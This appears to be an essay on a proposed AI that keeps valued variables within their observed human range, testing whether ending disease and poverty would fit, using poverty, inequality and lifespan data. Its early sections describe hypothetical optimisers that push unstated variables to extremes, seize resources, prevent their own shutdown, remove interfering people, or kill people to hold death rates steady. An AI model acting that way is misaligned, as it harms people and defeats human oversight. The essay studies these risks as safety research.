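# Best-off existing lives as evidence that ending disease and poverty stays within the human range

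## The proposal to keep valued things in range, and the argument from the best-off

A range-preserving AI is a proposed system that would learn which things people value and keep each of them within the range already observed. Like some other proposals in AI safety, it is meant to let a powerful system do useful work without remaking the world in ways its designers never considered. The valued things are variables, which can be higher or lower, such as years of healthy life, income or time spent with friends. Each variable's range depends on the reference set, meaning the cases used to measure it. This set could be all people now alive, all countries or all past years.

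One objection is that such an AI would prevent some of the best things a powerful AI could do. A world without disease or poverty has never existed, so it seems to lie out of range. One reply is that some people already live in health and prosperity, so giving everyone such a life may keep everything people value within the range of what people have already experienced. Whether this reply works depends on why anyone would want the range rule.

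### Why anyone would want the rule

The case for keeping valued things in range starts from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about optimisers, systems that search for whatever scores highest on some objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that an optimiser whose objective depends on only k of the n variables describing its situation "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* also reproduces the two points he made before this one, that people can hardly pin down their own values well enough to write them into an objective, and that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire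 resources whatever its task.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an AI driving a car with only one instruction, to get the passenger to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction omits a top speed, a limit on acceleration, the traffic rules, and the survival of the passenger and everyone else on the road. These omissions do no harm with a human driver, because the unstated variables either rise and fall with the stated goal or hardly change. Passengers, for example, normally survive the drive to the airport. A much more powerful search for speed will reach trips unlike any that human drivers take, where nothing keeps the unstated variables within their usual range.

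*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, examines a mathematical version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In their model, a state of the world is a list of n features, each with a lowest possible value, and a limit on resources rules out states with too much of everything. The true utility function depends on all the features, but the optimiser pursues a proxy, a simplified goal that depends on only some of them. The theorem is that when the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.

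The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while a feature it omits is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending them on a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so it was not at its maximum.

Neth's illustration has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends up at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of x = 3 and y = 3, where the total is 6, but slightly better than one of x = 2 and y = 2, where the total is 4. The theorem alone therefore does not establish harm. To establish it, Neth also assumes that some neglected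 feature is now above its minimum, and that any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. This seems a modest assumption about a world that people find at least tolerable.

A range rule changes the result. Suppose the lowest observed value of beauty is 2.5, so the optimiser must keep it at 2.5 or higher. Happiness then stops at about 3.84 and the total is about 6.34, close to the best possible. (A full range rule would also cap happiness at the highest level observed.) The rule doesn't require anyone to work out how much beauty is worth in units of happiness. It does require a way to measure beauty and a record of its past values. This can be hard to meet, because people often turn to proxies when they cannot measure what they care about.

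The other reason to stay in range is extremal Goodhart, where a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary conditions stops tracking it at extreme values. For example, a beating heart is a fair sign that someone is alive and well, but a powerful AI instructed to keep hearts beating could do so with unconscious bodies on machines.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, explains the mechanism in terms of search. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over a small set of possible worlds. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger set, where the agreement may break down. If it does, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of a good score on the right one, and the outcome should be about as good as a world picked at random, which would be very bad. Carlsmith adds that this does not prove that a slightly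 wrong goal must end in disaster, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

Something similar may happen to people's own judgement. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because they formed their theories on the same familiar cases. Far from those cases, their theories recommend very different worlds. On this view, the observed range is roughly where people know what they think.

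Several existing proposals resemble the range rule. In a research agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) ask how to train concepts that exclude highly atypical cases and how to penalise side effects. The article *Conservative concept* describes plans that stay close to the examples in an AI's training. If every example of moving a box across a room stays on the ground, a plan that stays on the ground is conservative even when the AI could fly. The purpose is to prevent the AI from automatically taking steps such as dismantling stars for raw material, without crippling it.

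In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should learn what to preserve by observing what typically happens. He borrows two test cases involving a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries sushi to a person who ordered it, and the AI should leave it alone. In the other, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the AI should take it off and not put it back. A formula that penalises any departure from the default course of events treats the two cases alike. An AI could tell them apart if it had noticed that people often eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts.

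Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, suggests drawing a box around human values and having the AI leave its contents undisturbed, even if the AI does not know exactly which of them count as values. The proposal assumes that people care by default only about variables they could in principle comprehend or influence fairly easily. Davidmanheim, in the discussion, rejects that claim because people can evaluate the situations they reach, but he adds that simple extrapolation from those situations gets worse with distance, which supports caution about going out of range.

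### Whether optimisers really go to extremes

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that Russell's remark holds only for an optimiser with perfect knowledge of its environment. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a pointless goal, would have to account for unknown physics and for distant rivals that might notice its factories. It would therefore avoid irreversible steps, spend its early effort on learning, and make paperclips only from resources it could safely spare.

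Readers of the post replied that the search for knowledge might also go to extremes. An AI looking for distant rivals would have reason to use much of the Earth's resources for a telescope, after making sure that nobody could switch the AI off. Another reader objected that the post never addresses the result from optimisation theory. The author answered that the classical theory lets an optimiser set variables freely, but some real-world states can never be undone. That is a fair point about the speed and order of events, but the author also concedes that the AI would eventually make the paperclips. The author concedes too that humanity is probably no more likely to survive, because an AI could store human DNA and regard our removal as reversible. Such caution protects the AI's goal, and it protects human values only where they coincide with that goal.

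Another objection comes from experience with neural networks. Training is very strong optimisation, yet the parameters of a trained network mostly stay at moderate values. In the theoretical limit of very wide networks, the average parameter hardly changes during training. Optimising for a quantity also does not necessarily produce a system that pursues that quantity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained very hard to predict text accurately, but it did not behave as though it were trying to make its text easier to predict.

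The observation about parameters seems irrelevant, since Russell's variables describe the situation an optimiser acts on and parameters describe the inside of a machine. The observation about GPT-3 is stronger, because it shows that optimising a system for X in training doesn't mean the system optimises the world for X. But it is weaker evidence about systems whose training rewards them for results in the world, and it doesn't challenge Russell's conditional claim, which concerns systems that do optimise.

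Armstrong has a doubt of his own. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, he grants that an AI with a modest target, such as making 15 widgets, has much less reason to set other things to extremes than one that maximises widgets without limit. Then he shows how the danger returns. Let v be the number of widgets and give the AI the utility −(v − 15)². In an uncertain world its expected utility is

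E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job. The first term rewards it for minimizing the variance of v, the spread of possible outcomes around their average. It can do that by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who might interfere.

A carelessly written range rule has the same problem. An AI that maximised the probability of keeping a valued variable between two bounds would have a reason to suppress every source of disturbance, including human freedom, which is a large one. The rule therefore has to cover people's control over their own affairs along with everything else they value, and it works better as a limit on what an AI may do while pursuing other tasks than as a quantity to maximise.

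### The objection from disease and poverty

A terminal value is something people value for its own sake, and happiness is the usual candidate. An instrumental proxy is something people value or measure only because it leads to a terminal value or indicates one. Neth's everyday examples are step counts as a proxy for health and gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. One variable can be both, since a person may value health for itself and also for the work it makes possible.

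The objection to a range-preserving AI is that zero disease and zero poverty are extreme values. Neither rate can go any lower, no country has ever been free of disease, and the world has never been free of poverty. In the model above, an optimiser leaves the features it neglects at their lowest possible values. A system designed to flag such values would therefore flag the end of malaria as well as the end of beauty.

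An AI built to keep valued things in their usual range might go beyond raising an alarm and cause harm to keep them there. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* quotes an older discussion of low-impact AI, which warns against an AI that cures cancer and then kills a corresponding number of people to keep the planetary death rate level. Armstrong expects the first version of his conservative agent to be "far too conservative". An AI surgeon built the same way might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

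Part of the difficulty is working out what people value from what they do. An AI that saw only successful trips to the airport might conclude that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since every trip adds some. Examples of bad trips help, because they add carbon dioxide too, but they do not settle every case. If the AI leaves a real value off its list, people may lose that value altogether, whereas adding a spurious one loses them only the improvements it rules out. This favours a long list, but a longer list contains more variables that ending disease or poverty would push out of range, such as the death rate and the number of hospital patients.

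Distinguishing terminal values from proxies avoids this problem. Nobody minds an unprecedented fall in the number of hospital patients if that number mattered only out of concern for the patients. A range rule that covers only terminal values could let the number fall to zero, provided the people who would have been patients live the kinds of lives some people already live.

### The argument from the best-off

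That thought leads to the reply based on existing lives, called the argument from the best-off. The reconstruction below has four premises and makes explicit what the reply has to assume.

1. A variable is in range if each person's value lies within the range now found among people.
2. Some living people already have health and prosperity at the levels proposed for all.
3. Everyone could have them at once without pushing another valued variable out of range.
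4. The variables people value for their own sake are features of individual lives.

The conclusion is that universal health and prosperity need leave no valued variable out of range, where "valued" means valued for its own sake.

The conclusion follows for any variable that people value for its own sake. By premise 4, the variable is a feature of individual lives, so each person has some level of it and the test in premise 1 applies. If the variable is health or prosperity, everyone in the proposed world has it at the proposed level. By premise 2, some living person has that level now, so everyone's level lies within the present range. If the variable is something else, such as friendship or freedom, then by premise 3 there is a way for everyone to be healthy and prosperous at once that keeps this variable and all the others in range.

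Premise 1 specifies what the AI measures. If the rule also restricted group statistics, a world without disease could violate it even though no individual life in that world was new. Premise 2 is a factual claim whose truth depends on how ambitious the proposal is. Many people are free of serious illness at any given moment, but if the proposal is that nobody should ever fall ill, the argument works only if some living person has never been ill.

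Looking at today's best-off people cannot by itself establish premise 3. Part of what a rich villager's money buys may be the labour of other people, most of whom are poor. If everyone became as rich, the same income might not buy the same life. The simplest defence of the premise is a no-interference assumption, which holds that what a change does for one person does not depend on how many others receive it.

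Premise 4 excludes terminal values that belong only to groups. Someone who values equality or the survival of a language for its own sake values something that no individual life contains. The proof would not cover it, because premise 1 gives a test only for variables that take a value for each person.

The argument also depends on the reason for the rule, which is that the usual signs of a good life may no longer indicate one in unfamiliar conditions (extremal Goodhart). The life of a healthy and prosperous person is familiar. Other people can observe it, and the person can report whether it is good, which nobody can yet do for a life of permanent artificial bliss. So the evidence from existing lives addresses the worry behind the rule as well as satisfying its wording. But all of that evidence comes from a world in which healthy and prosperous people live alongside the sick and the poor.

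## Variables of persons and variables of populations

Premise 1 applies the range to each person separately. The alternative is to also set ranges for population figures, such as the disease rate or average lifespan. Whether a world where everyone is healthy falls within those ranges depends on which figures are included and which populations count as precedents.

### Properties of people and of groups

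In 1961 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Herbert Menzel classified the properties of groups by the information needed to determine them. Analytical properties, such as a country's average income, are calculated from a property of each member. Structural properties, such as the proportion of friendships that cross a religious divide, are calculated from relations between members. Global properties, such as having a written constitution, require no information about individual members.

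Poverty rates, inequality and average lifespan are all analytical properties, meaning they can be calculated from individual values. For these variables, the dispute over premise 1 is whether the calculated figure needs a range of its own. The gap between persons and populations is wider for structural and global properties, because a list of everyone's income and lifespan doesn't determine them. For example, a language could die out while all its former speakers stayed rich and healthy.

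Lazarsfeld and Menzel also classified the properties of members, and one category, the contextual property, is a problem for premise 1. A contextual property describes a person by a property of their group, such as living in a town with high unemployment. Living in a world where one person in ten is extremely poor is, grammatically, a fact about each person. The value is the same for everyone alive, so its range among people is a single point, and ending poverty would move everyone out of that range. The argument from the best-off therefore works only if premise 1 excludes contextual properties of this kind.

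Epidemiologists face a similar distinction when they look for the causes of disease. Geoffrey Rose's *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) distinguishes the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why a population has its rate of illness. In his example, everyone in a country smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients there with healthy people would find only differences in susceptibility, because both groups smoke the same amount. To learn why the country has so much lung cancer, they would have to compare it with a country where people smoke less.

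Rose matched these questions with two strategies for prevention. Doctors can protect the people at highest risk, or they can remove the causes of the rate of disease across the whole population. Rose thought that finding and controlling the causes of the rate should come first. When this works, each person ends up in a state that healthy people are already in, while the rate may reach a level nobody has seen before. His argument also implies that comparing the best-off with their neighbours cannot show how much they benefit from conditions that everyone in the population shares.

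### The two readings

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values that n people now have of some variable, such as years of healthy life, and let y₁, …, yₙ be their values after a proposed change. On the individual-level reading, the variable is in range if

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) for every person i.

The population-level reading keeps that condition and adds another. It needs a statistic f, which turns a whole list of values into one number, and a reference set R of populations. The statistic is in range if

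min f(r) ≤ f(y₁, …, yₙ) ≤ max f(r), where r runs over the populations in R.

An AI could apply this condition to several statistics at once, such as the average and the share of people below some threshold. It would still need the condition on persons, because a condition on statistics doesn't protect each individual. For example, the average could hold steady if one person's years of healthy life fell to ten and everyone else gained a little.

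The population-level reading compares a new average with earlier averages, which usually fill a much narrower band than individual values do. An average can therefore go out of range even if no individual does. If every individual value lies between 40 and 80, the average must too, but it can still be higher than any earlier average.

Suppose a population has ten people, whose healthy lives last 40, 50, 55, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 75 and 80 years. An AI then finds a way to give all ten of them 80 healthy years.

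| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest value | 40 and 80 | 80 and 80 |
| Mean | 62.5 | 80 |
| Share below 60 years | 30% | 0 |
| Gini index | about 0.10 | 0 |

The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person in a large population has everything. One way to calculate it is to add up the differences between all pairs of people, then divide by the number of people times their combined total. Before the change, the differences between the 45 pairs add up to 637 years and the ten lives total 625 years, so the index is 637/(10 × 625), or about 0.10.

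This change is in range on the individual-level reading, because everyone stays between 40 and 80 years. Cutting everyone to 40 years would also be in range on that reading. Yet all three statistics have changed greatly, and the share below 60 and the Gini index are at their lowest possible values.

The drop in inequality is unavoidable once nearly everyone approaches the top of the individual range. Nobody may go above 80, so the closer the average gets to 80, the less people can differ. For any given mean between 40 and 80, inequality within that range is greatest when everyone is at either 40 or 80. In a large group with a mean of 78, that would be 95% of people at 80 and 5% at 40, and the Gini index would still be only about 0.024. An AI that followed premise 1 and made almost everyone as healthy as the healthiest would therefore produce an unusually equal population.

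### Which populations count as precedents

At any moment the world has one poverty rate, one average lifespan and one Gini index for income. If the reference set contains only the present world, the range of each statistic is a single point, and any change breaks the rule. One patient's recovery would move the disease rate out of range. The population-level reading is therefore unusable until someone chooses a larger reference set.

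One possible set is the world in all past years. It contains only things that have happened to humanity as a whole, so it is a cautious guide, but it also puts every new record out of range. Smallpox eradication would have been out of range, since the world's smallpox rate had never been zero before.

Another choice is to take the ranges from all countries today, or from all countries in all years with records. These ranges are much wider, because countries differ far more from one another than the world differs from one decade to the next. But using them assumes that the whole world could be like one of its countries, even though each country trades with, borrows from and hires from others. Premise 3 makes the same assumption about persons. A range also depends only on its lowest and highest cases, so one very small country or one faulty survey can determine what the AI may do.

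The groups could be even smaller. Many villages have no extreme poverty, and many households have no income inequality if their members pool what they earn. If the reference set includes every group of people, down to groups of one, the average ranges as widely as individual values do, from 40 to 80 in the example. The lowest Gini index is zero, because a group of one has no inequality, and the share below 60 years ranges from 0 to 100%. The change that gives all ten people 80 years then passes the population-level test too.

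The two readings differ partly over how large a group has to be before its example counts. If the range rule is meant to guard against familiar measures failing in unfamiliar conditions, a household without poverty is weak evidence about a world without it, because the household can still buy from and work for poorer people outside. A country is better evidence, and a large country that trades little would be better still.

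### Extreme poverty

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts their number at 811 million in 2026, about one person in ten, the same rate as in 2019. In 1990 the number was around 2.3 billion, according to the Bank's *Poverty* page. Mahler (2026), in *Past, Present, and Future*, estimates that around 60% of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1950. He extrapolates from later surveys and data on economic growth, so the early figures are very uncertain, but the rate has clearly fallen since then.

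The global extreme poverty rate has ranged from about 10% to about 60% since 1950, so a world without extreme poverty is outside that range. Across today's countries, however, the range includes zero or comes very close to it. Mahler reports that most of the countries that made rapid progress in past decades have completely or nearly eradicated extreme poverty, and he names China and South Korea as examples. In Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, close to half the population is still extremely poor.

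Mahler projects that if countries stay on their present paths, the global rate of extreme poverty will rise to around 15% by 2050, and over 600 million more people will be extremely poor. That rate is well within the historical range since 1950. An AI that used this range as its only test would accept the increase and reject the end of poverty.

The figures also depend on where the poverty line is set. The World Bank raised it from $2.15 to $3.00 in 2025, mainly because the national poverty lines behind it had changed. Such a change alters the measured poverty rate even if nobody's life changes. New surveys also alter the measured rate, though by less. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) revised its estimate for 2024 from 10.3% to 10.4%, which is trivial for most purposes but a problem for a rule with a strict cutoff near the current rate.

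The argument from the best-off is about prosperity, however, and someone on $4 a day is not prosperous. About 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day. The World Bank's standard of prosperity is $28 a day, roughly the average income in a country just reaching high-income status. *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) describes the Prosperity Gap, the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach that standard. The gap is two for a person on $14 a day and four for a person on $7 a day.

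The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* gives a world average gap of close to 13 in 1981 and 4.5 in 2026. If everyone had exactly $28 a day, the gap would be one, far below any world average recorded. East Asia and the Pacific shows how far a large region can move in 45 years. Its gap fell from about 21 in 1981 to 2.5 in 2026, which is still above one.

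Many countries have ended extreme poverty, as measured by the $3 line, but probably none has achieved universal prosperity, with every resident above $28 a day. Mahler notes that many of the countries that have ended extreme poverty still have poverty by other definitions, partly because richer countries set higher poverty lines.

### Inequality of income

Researchers usually quote the Gini index for income on a scale from 0 to 100. *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic 2024) puts the index for the whole world at about 50 in 1820, 62 on the eve of the First World War, between 67 and 70 in the second half of the twentieth century, and 60 in 2018. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth* (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner 2025), which uses household surveys from 170 countries, finds that the index fell from 70 in 1990 to 62 in 2019. It rose during the Covid-19 pandemic and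 came down to 61.4 by 2024. Over two centuries, the world's index has therefore ranged from roughly 50 to 70.

If universal prosperity meant the same income for everyone, the index would be zero. No country is close to zero. Even in Europe, the region with the least income inequality, people in the top tenth earn on average 19 times as much as people in the bottom half (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, *World Inequality Report 2026*, 2025).

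The choice of measure matters here too. In the series that Gómez-Carrera and colleagues use, the top tenth received 52% of world income in 1980 and 53% in 2025, while the bottom half's share rose from 6% to 8%. This looks much less like progress than the fall in the Gini index since 1990. These figures are for income before tax, and household surveys tend to miss some of the income of the very rich. Milanovic adds that income gaps in dollars have grown over the past thirty years even as relative inequality fell. An AI with a range for "inequality" would need to know which of these measures people care about.

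Inequality among all the people in the world consists of differences between countries and differences within them. Garcia Rojas and colleagues separate the two using the mean log deviation, an index that splits exactly into a part for each. In 2019 about two-thirds of global inequality was between countries. The part within countries rose from 0.244 in 1990 to 0.270 in 2010, then fell to 0.243 in 2019. This average combines increases in some countries with decreases in others. Milanovic finds that inequality rose in many large countries after the late twentieth century, including the United States, China, Russia and India, and held steady or fell slightly in Latin America. Lønborg and Yonzan report that the number of economies with a Gini index above 40, out of 169, fell from 72 in 1995 to 43 in 2024.

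A more modest proposal is to bring every country to the same average income while leaving inequality within each country unchanged. On these numbers, the world's mean log deviation would fall from about 0.73 to about 0.24. Milanovic's estimate for 1820 is 0.35 for inequality within countries alone, so the world would probably be more equal than at any time since then. He says that some of his nineteenth-century figures are little better than educated guesses, but the gap is large enough that this conclusion seems fairly safe.

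Ending absolute poverty is different because it need not reduce inequality. Lønborg and Yonzan give the example of two people on $10 and $20 a day whose incomes both rise by 10%, to $11 and $22. The richer person still has twice as much, so relative inequality is unchanged. Similarly, doubling incomes of $2 and $20 a day lifts the poorer person over the $3 poverty line but leaves the ratio at ten to one.

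Growth of that kind would carry the richest people above the highest income now found, which would violate premise 1. But poverty can end without a fall in inequality even if nobody goes above the present maximum. For example, a group of ten people might have one person on $2 a day, eight on $4 and one on $100. If the poorest person moves up to $4 and one of the people already on $4 moves up to $100, extreme poverty falls from 10% to zero, nobody's income falls and every income stays between $2 and $100. The Gini index rises from 65.8 to 66.2.

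Something similar happened in China, which went from deep poverty to almost no extreme poverty while inequality among its citizens rose. Its growth still reduced global inequality, because most Chinese people had been poor by world standards. China's average income is now high enough that Garcia Rojas and colleagues expect further growth there to increase global inequality.

How far inequality has to fall depends on how high the minimum income is compared with the average. If L is the lowest income and m is the average, the Gini index cannot exceed 100 × (1 − L/m). It approaches that limit when almost everyone has the minimum and a tiny group has all the rest. When the minimum is $3 a day and the average is ten times that, the limit is 90, so the present level of inequality could easily continue. With a minimum of $28 a day, an index of 50 or above requires an average of at least $56 a day,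 about double the average income of a country that is just becoming a high-income one. A world only just rich enough to give everyone $28 would be more equal than at any time in the past two centuries, but a much richer world could do the same and still be as unequal as the world of 1820.

"Prosperity for everyone" could mean a minimum or a level that all people share, and these have very different consequences for inequality. The objection about poverty concerns only a minimum, but Premise 2 refers to health and prosperity "at the levels proposed for all", which allows either interpretation.

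### Ages at death

Healthy years are hard to count, and comparisons of health between rich and poor across countries lack consistent data, according to the Health Foundation's *Inequalities in life expectancy* (2024). Records of age at death are much better and go back further. Researchers can use them to calculate life disparity, which *A Decomposition of Life Expectancy and Life Disparity* defines as the average number of years of life lost due to death. The number of years lost at each death is how much longer people of that age could expect to live. If everyone died at the same age, life disparity would be zero.

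Vaupel, Zhang and van Raalte (2011), in *Life expectancy and disparity*, compared 40 developed countries and regions from 1840 to 2009. In 89 of those 170 years, the country where men had the highest life expectancy also had the lowest life disparity among men, mainly because the leading countries were the best at preventing early deaths. The disparity due to people dying at different old ages stayed roughly constant.

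If the numbers in the ten-person example are read as ages at death, they show why early deaths matter so much. If the person who dies at 40 lived ten more years, the mean would rise from 62.5 to 63.5 and the Gini index would fall from 0.102 to 0.086. If the person who dies at 80 lived ten more years instead, the mean would rise by the same amount, but the index would rise to 0.114 and that person would no longer be within the individual range. Longer lives therefore make lifespans more or less equal depending on who gets the extra years.

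This is why average lifespan and the spread of lifespans do not always change together, so a range for one cannot substitute for a range for the other. Smits and Monden (2011), in *Life expectancy record holders not most equal*, objected that the countries with the highest life expectancy are not the most equal when compared with other countries at the same life expectancy. Monden and Smits (2012), in *Length of life inequality and life expectancy in 194 countries*, plotted the data behind the objection, which Vaupel and colleagues replied that they did not dispute. Aburto et al. (2020), in *Dynamics of life expectancy and life span equality*, found that in recent decades life expectancy and equality of lifespans have occasionally moved in opposite directions, either because death rates improved more among the old or because progress in midlife slowed.

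Rich countries differ a good deal in how widely ages at death are spread. *Flat-of-the-curve medicine* measures this spread by the standard deviation of age at death. Across 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average fell almost in a straight line from 1960 to 1995. In 1960 the standard deviation was up to seven years larger in Italy, Portugal and Japan than in the United States, but by 2005 it was almost three years larger in the United States.

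If everyone lived to the same healthy old age, the disparity in lifespans would be zero, which no population has come near. More realistically, universal health would end early deaths, but people would still die at a variety of old ages. Since the late-life part of the disparity has changed little, the total would probably fall to about the size of that part and stay there. That would still be below the lowest national figures so far. Even in Japan, Spain and Sweden, all leaders in health, about a quarter of newborns would die before 75 at the death rates Vaupel and colleagues give.

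In 1840, someone could have made the argument from the best-off about long life. Even in the most egalitarian societies of that time, most newborns died young, but a fortunate minority survived to old age. The highest national life expectancy has since risen from 46 years, for Swedish women, to above 87, for Japanese women. Most of the added years took people to ages that some were already reaching in 1840, so the change stayed largely within the existing range for individuals, but it raised the national average far beyond any previously recorded. Birth rates also fell over the same transition, as Aburto et al. note, and nobody could have predicted this by looking at the people already living to old age.

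## What the healthiest and most prosperous lives show

Premise 2 is that some people already have the levels of health and prosperity proposed for everyone. This is easy to support for prosperity, since hundreds of millions of people meet the standard if it is set at the World Bank's $28 a day. It is harder for health, because "abolishing disease" could mean that everyone becomes as healthy as the healthiest people of their age are now, or that nobody has any disease at any age.

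### Two meanings of abolishing disease

The long-running Global Burden of Disease study estimates how common several hundred diseases and injuries are in each country. Live Science's *Are You the 5 Percent?* reports the study's finding that only 4.3% of people, about 300 million, had no health problem in 2013. In developed countries, about 36% of children under five had no health problem, compared with 0.03% of people aged 80 or over. Many of the problems are minor, such as cavities and tension headaches, which each affect more than a tenth of the world's population.

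The 2015 round, *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, measures how much health people lose. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Most people had a combined weight above 0.01, which the study classes as mild disability or worse. From age 60, more than half had a combined weight above 0.1. Nearly everyone had some disability by age 55 in the least developed countries and by 75 in the most developed.

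The estimates for individuals come from simulated populations in which having one condition doesn't change the chance of having another. If illnesses cluster in the same people, perfect health is more common than estimated. For example, if two conditions each affect half of a population, a quarter of people have neither when the conditions are independent, but half have neither when the same people have both.

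These figures describe people at one moment, so they don't show that anyone has lived a whole life without disease. The 2015 round estimated about 17 billion new upper respiratory infections that year, more than two for every person alive. It is very unlikely that anyone has reached old age without ever being ill.

At almost every age, some people are in perfect health. An AI that compared people's health with that of existing people only one age at a time could therefore let everyone have perfect health at almost every age, which would come close to ending disease altogether. An AI that compared the total health lost over a whole life would stop earlier, because probably nobody who has lived a long life has been in perfect health throughout.

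Premise 1 doesn't specify which of these variables the AI should use, but the reason for the range rule favours D. People know from experience what a healthy year is like, but not how someone would turn out after eighty years without a single illness.

Premise 2 is true if abolishing disease means making everyone as healthy as the healthiest people now, and almost certainly false if it means that nobody ever falls ill. The first, more modest goal still covers much of what the objection was about. Billions of people have never had malaria, and for nearly every other serious disease there are people who reached old age without it. The difficulty is in avoiding all of these diseases in one life.

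### The joint range

The joint range of several variables is the set of combinations that have occurred together. Suppose one person has a high income and little free time, while another has a low income and plenty of free time. High income and plenty of free time are each in range, but having both may be outside the joint range. Premise 1 applies to each variable separately, so it would allow the combination.

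Requiring a precedent for every exact combination would be far too strict. Twelve variables with ten levels each have a trillion possible combinations, but only about eight billion people are alive, so more than 99% of those combinations have no living example. A usable rule would have to accept combinations close to existing ones, or consider only variables that seem likely to affect one another.

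The Global Burden of Disease study itself combines separate observations into a standard for how long people could have lived. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the study, uses this standard to calculate the years of life lost to early deaths. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* takes the lowest death rate observed at each age, in either sex and any year the study covers, among places that had more than 5 million people in 2016. It treats these rates as though one population had them all.

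An invented example with two countries shows the effect.

| | Share who reach 60 | Share of those who reach 90 | Share of all who reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| Country B | 90% | 45% | 41% |
| Best of each | 98% | 45% | 44% |

Both numbers behind the last row come from real people (in the example), but neither country has the two together.

In the reference table, life expectancy at birth is just under 89 years. A 15-year-old can expect another 74 years and a 65-year-old another 25.7, according to the values reproduced in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. None of the populations used to build the table can exceed these figures, and one could match them only if it had the lowest death rate at every age.

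No country had reached it in 2016. Japanese women came closest, with a life expectancy of 86.9 years at birth and another 24.2 years at age 65, according to *Global, regional, and national under-5 mortality, adult mortality, age-specific mortality*. Among men, life expectancy was highest in Singapore at birth and in Kuwait at age 65.

It may not always be possible to combine the lowest death rates. If a population loses many frail people in middle age, those who reach 90 may be unusually robust, so its low death rate at 90 would depend partly on its high death rate at 50. Some old people also exaggerate their ages, which makes death rates at the ages they claim look too low.

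However, this kind of combination has proved attainable before. The reference table for the study's 2010 round had a life expectancy at birth of about 86 years, which Japanese women had passed by 2016. They were already close to it in 2010, so this is only mild evidence against treating every unobserved combination as suspect.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further and set its standard outside the observed range. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that the WHO used the highest national life expectancy projected for 2050, on the grounds that some deaths are preventable even where death rates are lowest. This seems reasonable for measuring lost years, but it would defeat the purpose of a range-preserving AI, since the projection describes lives that nobody has yet lived.

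Combining long life with good health may be harder than combining low death rates at different ages. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports the study's latest round, which runs to 2023. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) use that round's data in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* to calculate the morbidity gap, which is life expectancy minus healthy life expectancy. Healthy life expectancy discounts each year by the severity of a person's conditions, so ten years lived with a disability weight of 0.1 add one year to the gap.

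The worldwide gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, or from 13.6% to 14.5% of life. The central estimates rose in 203 of 204 countries and territories. The gap was 12.7 years in high-income countries, and it was generally larger where people lived longer. Countries can therefore achieve the longest lives or the fewest years of poor health, but the two occur in different countries.

This is partly because people who live longer have more time to be ill. The gap is less clearly related to life expectancy when measured as a share of life. Still, an AI that gave everyone the lifespan of the longest-lived populations, using those populations' methods, would probably also give them more years of back pain and hearing loss.

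The argument from the best-off is stronger when it takes one person's whole life as its model. Some people live into their nineties with little illness and enough money, so a life like theirs is within the joint range. A life that combines one person's heart, another's income and a third's friendships satisfies premise 1 just as easily, but there is less evidence that it would be good.

### Record lifespans

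The top of the range has also risen. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that the world's highest national life expectancy for women had risen by three months a year for 160 years. The rise for men was slightly slower but just as steady, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*.

Experts repeatedly said life expectancy was near its ceiling. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, reports that life expectancy exceeded these predicted limits on average within five years of their publication. Vaupel thought the linear rise in maximum life expectancy was itself a reason to expect further increases.

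The demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé disagreed in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* They reassessed the data over a longer period and found that the pace at which life expectancy rose had varied with the causes of progress, and was faster during the fight against infectious diseases than during the later progress against heart disease.

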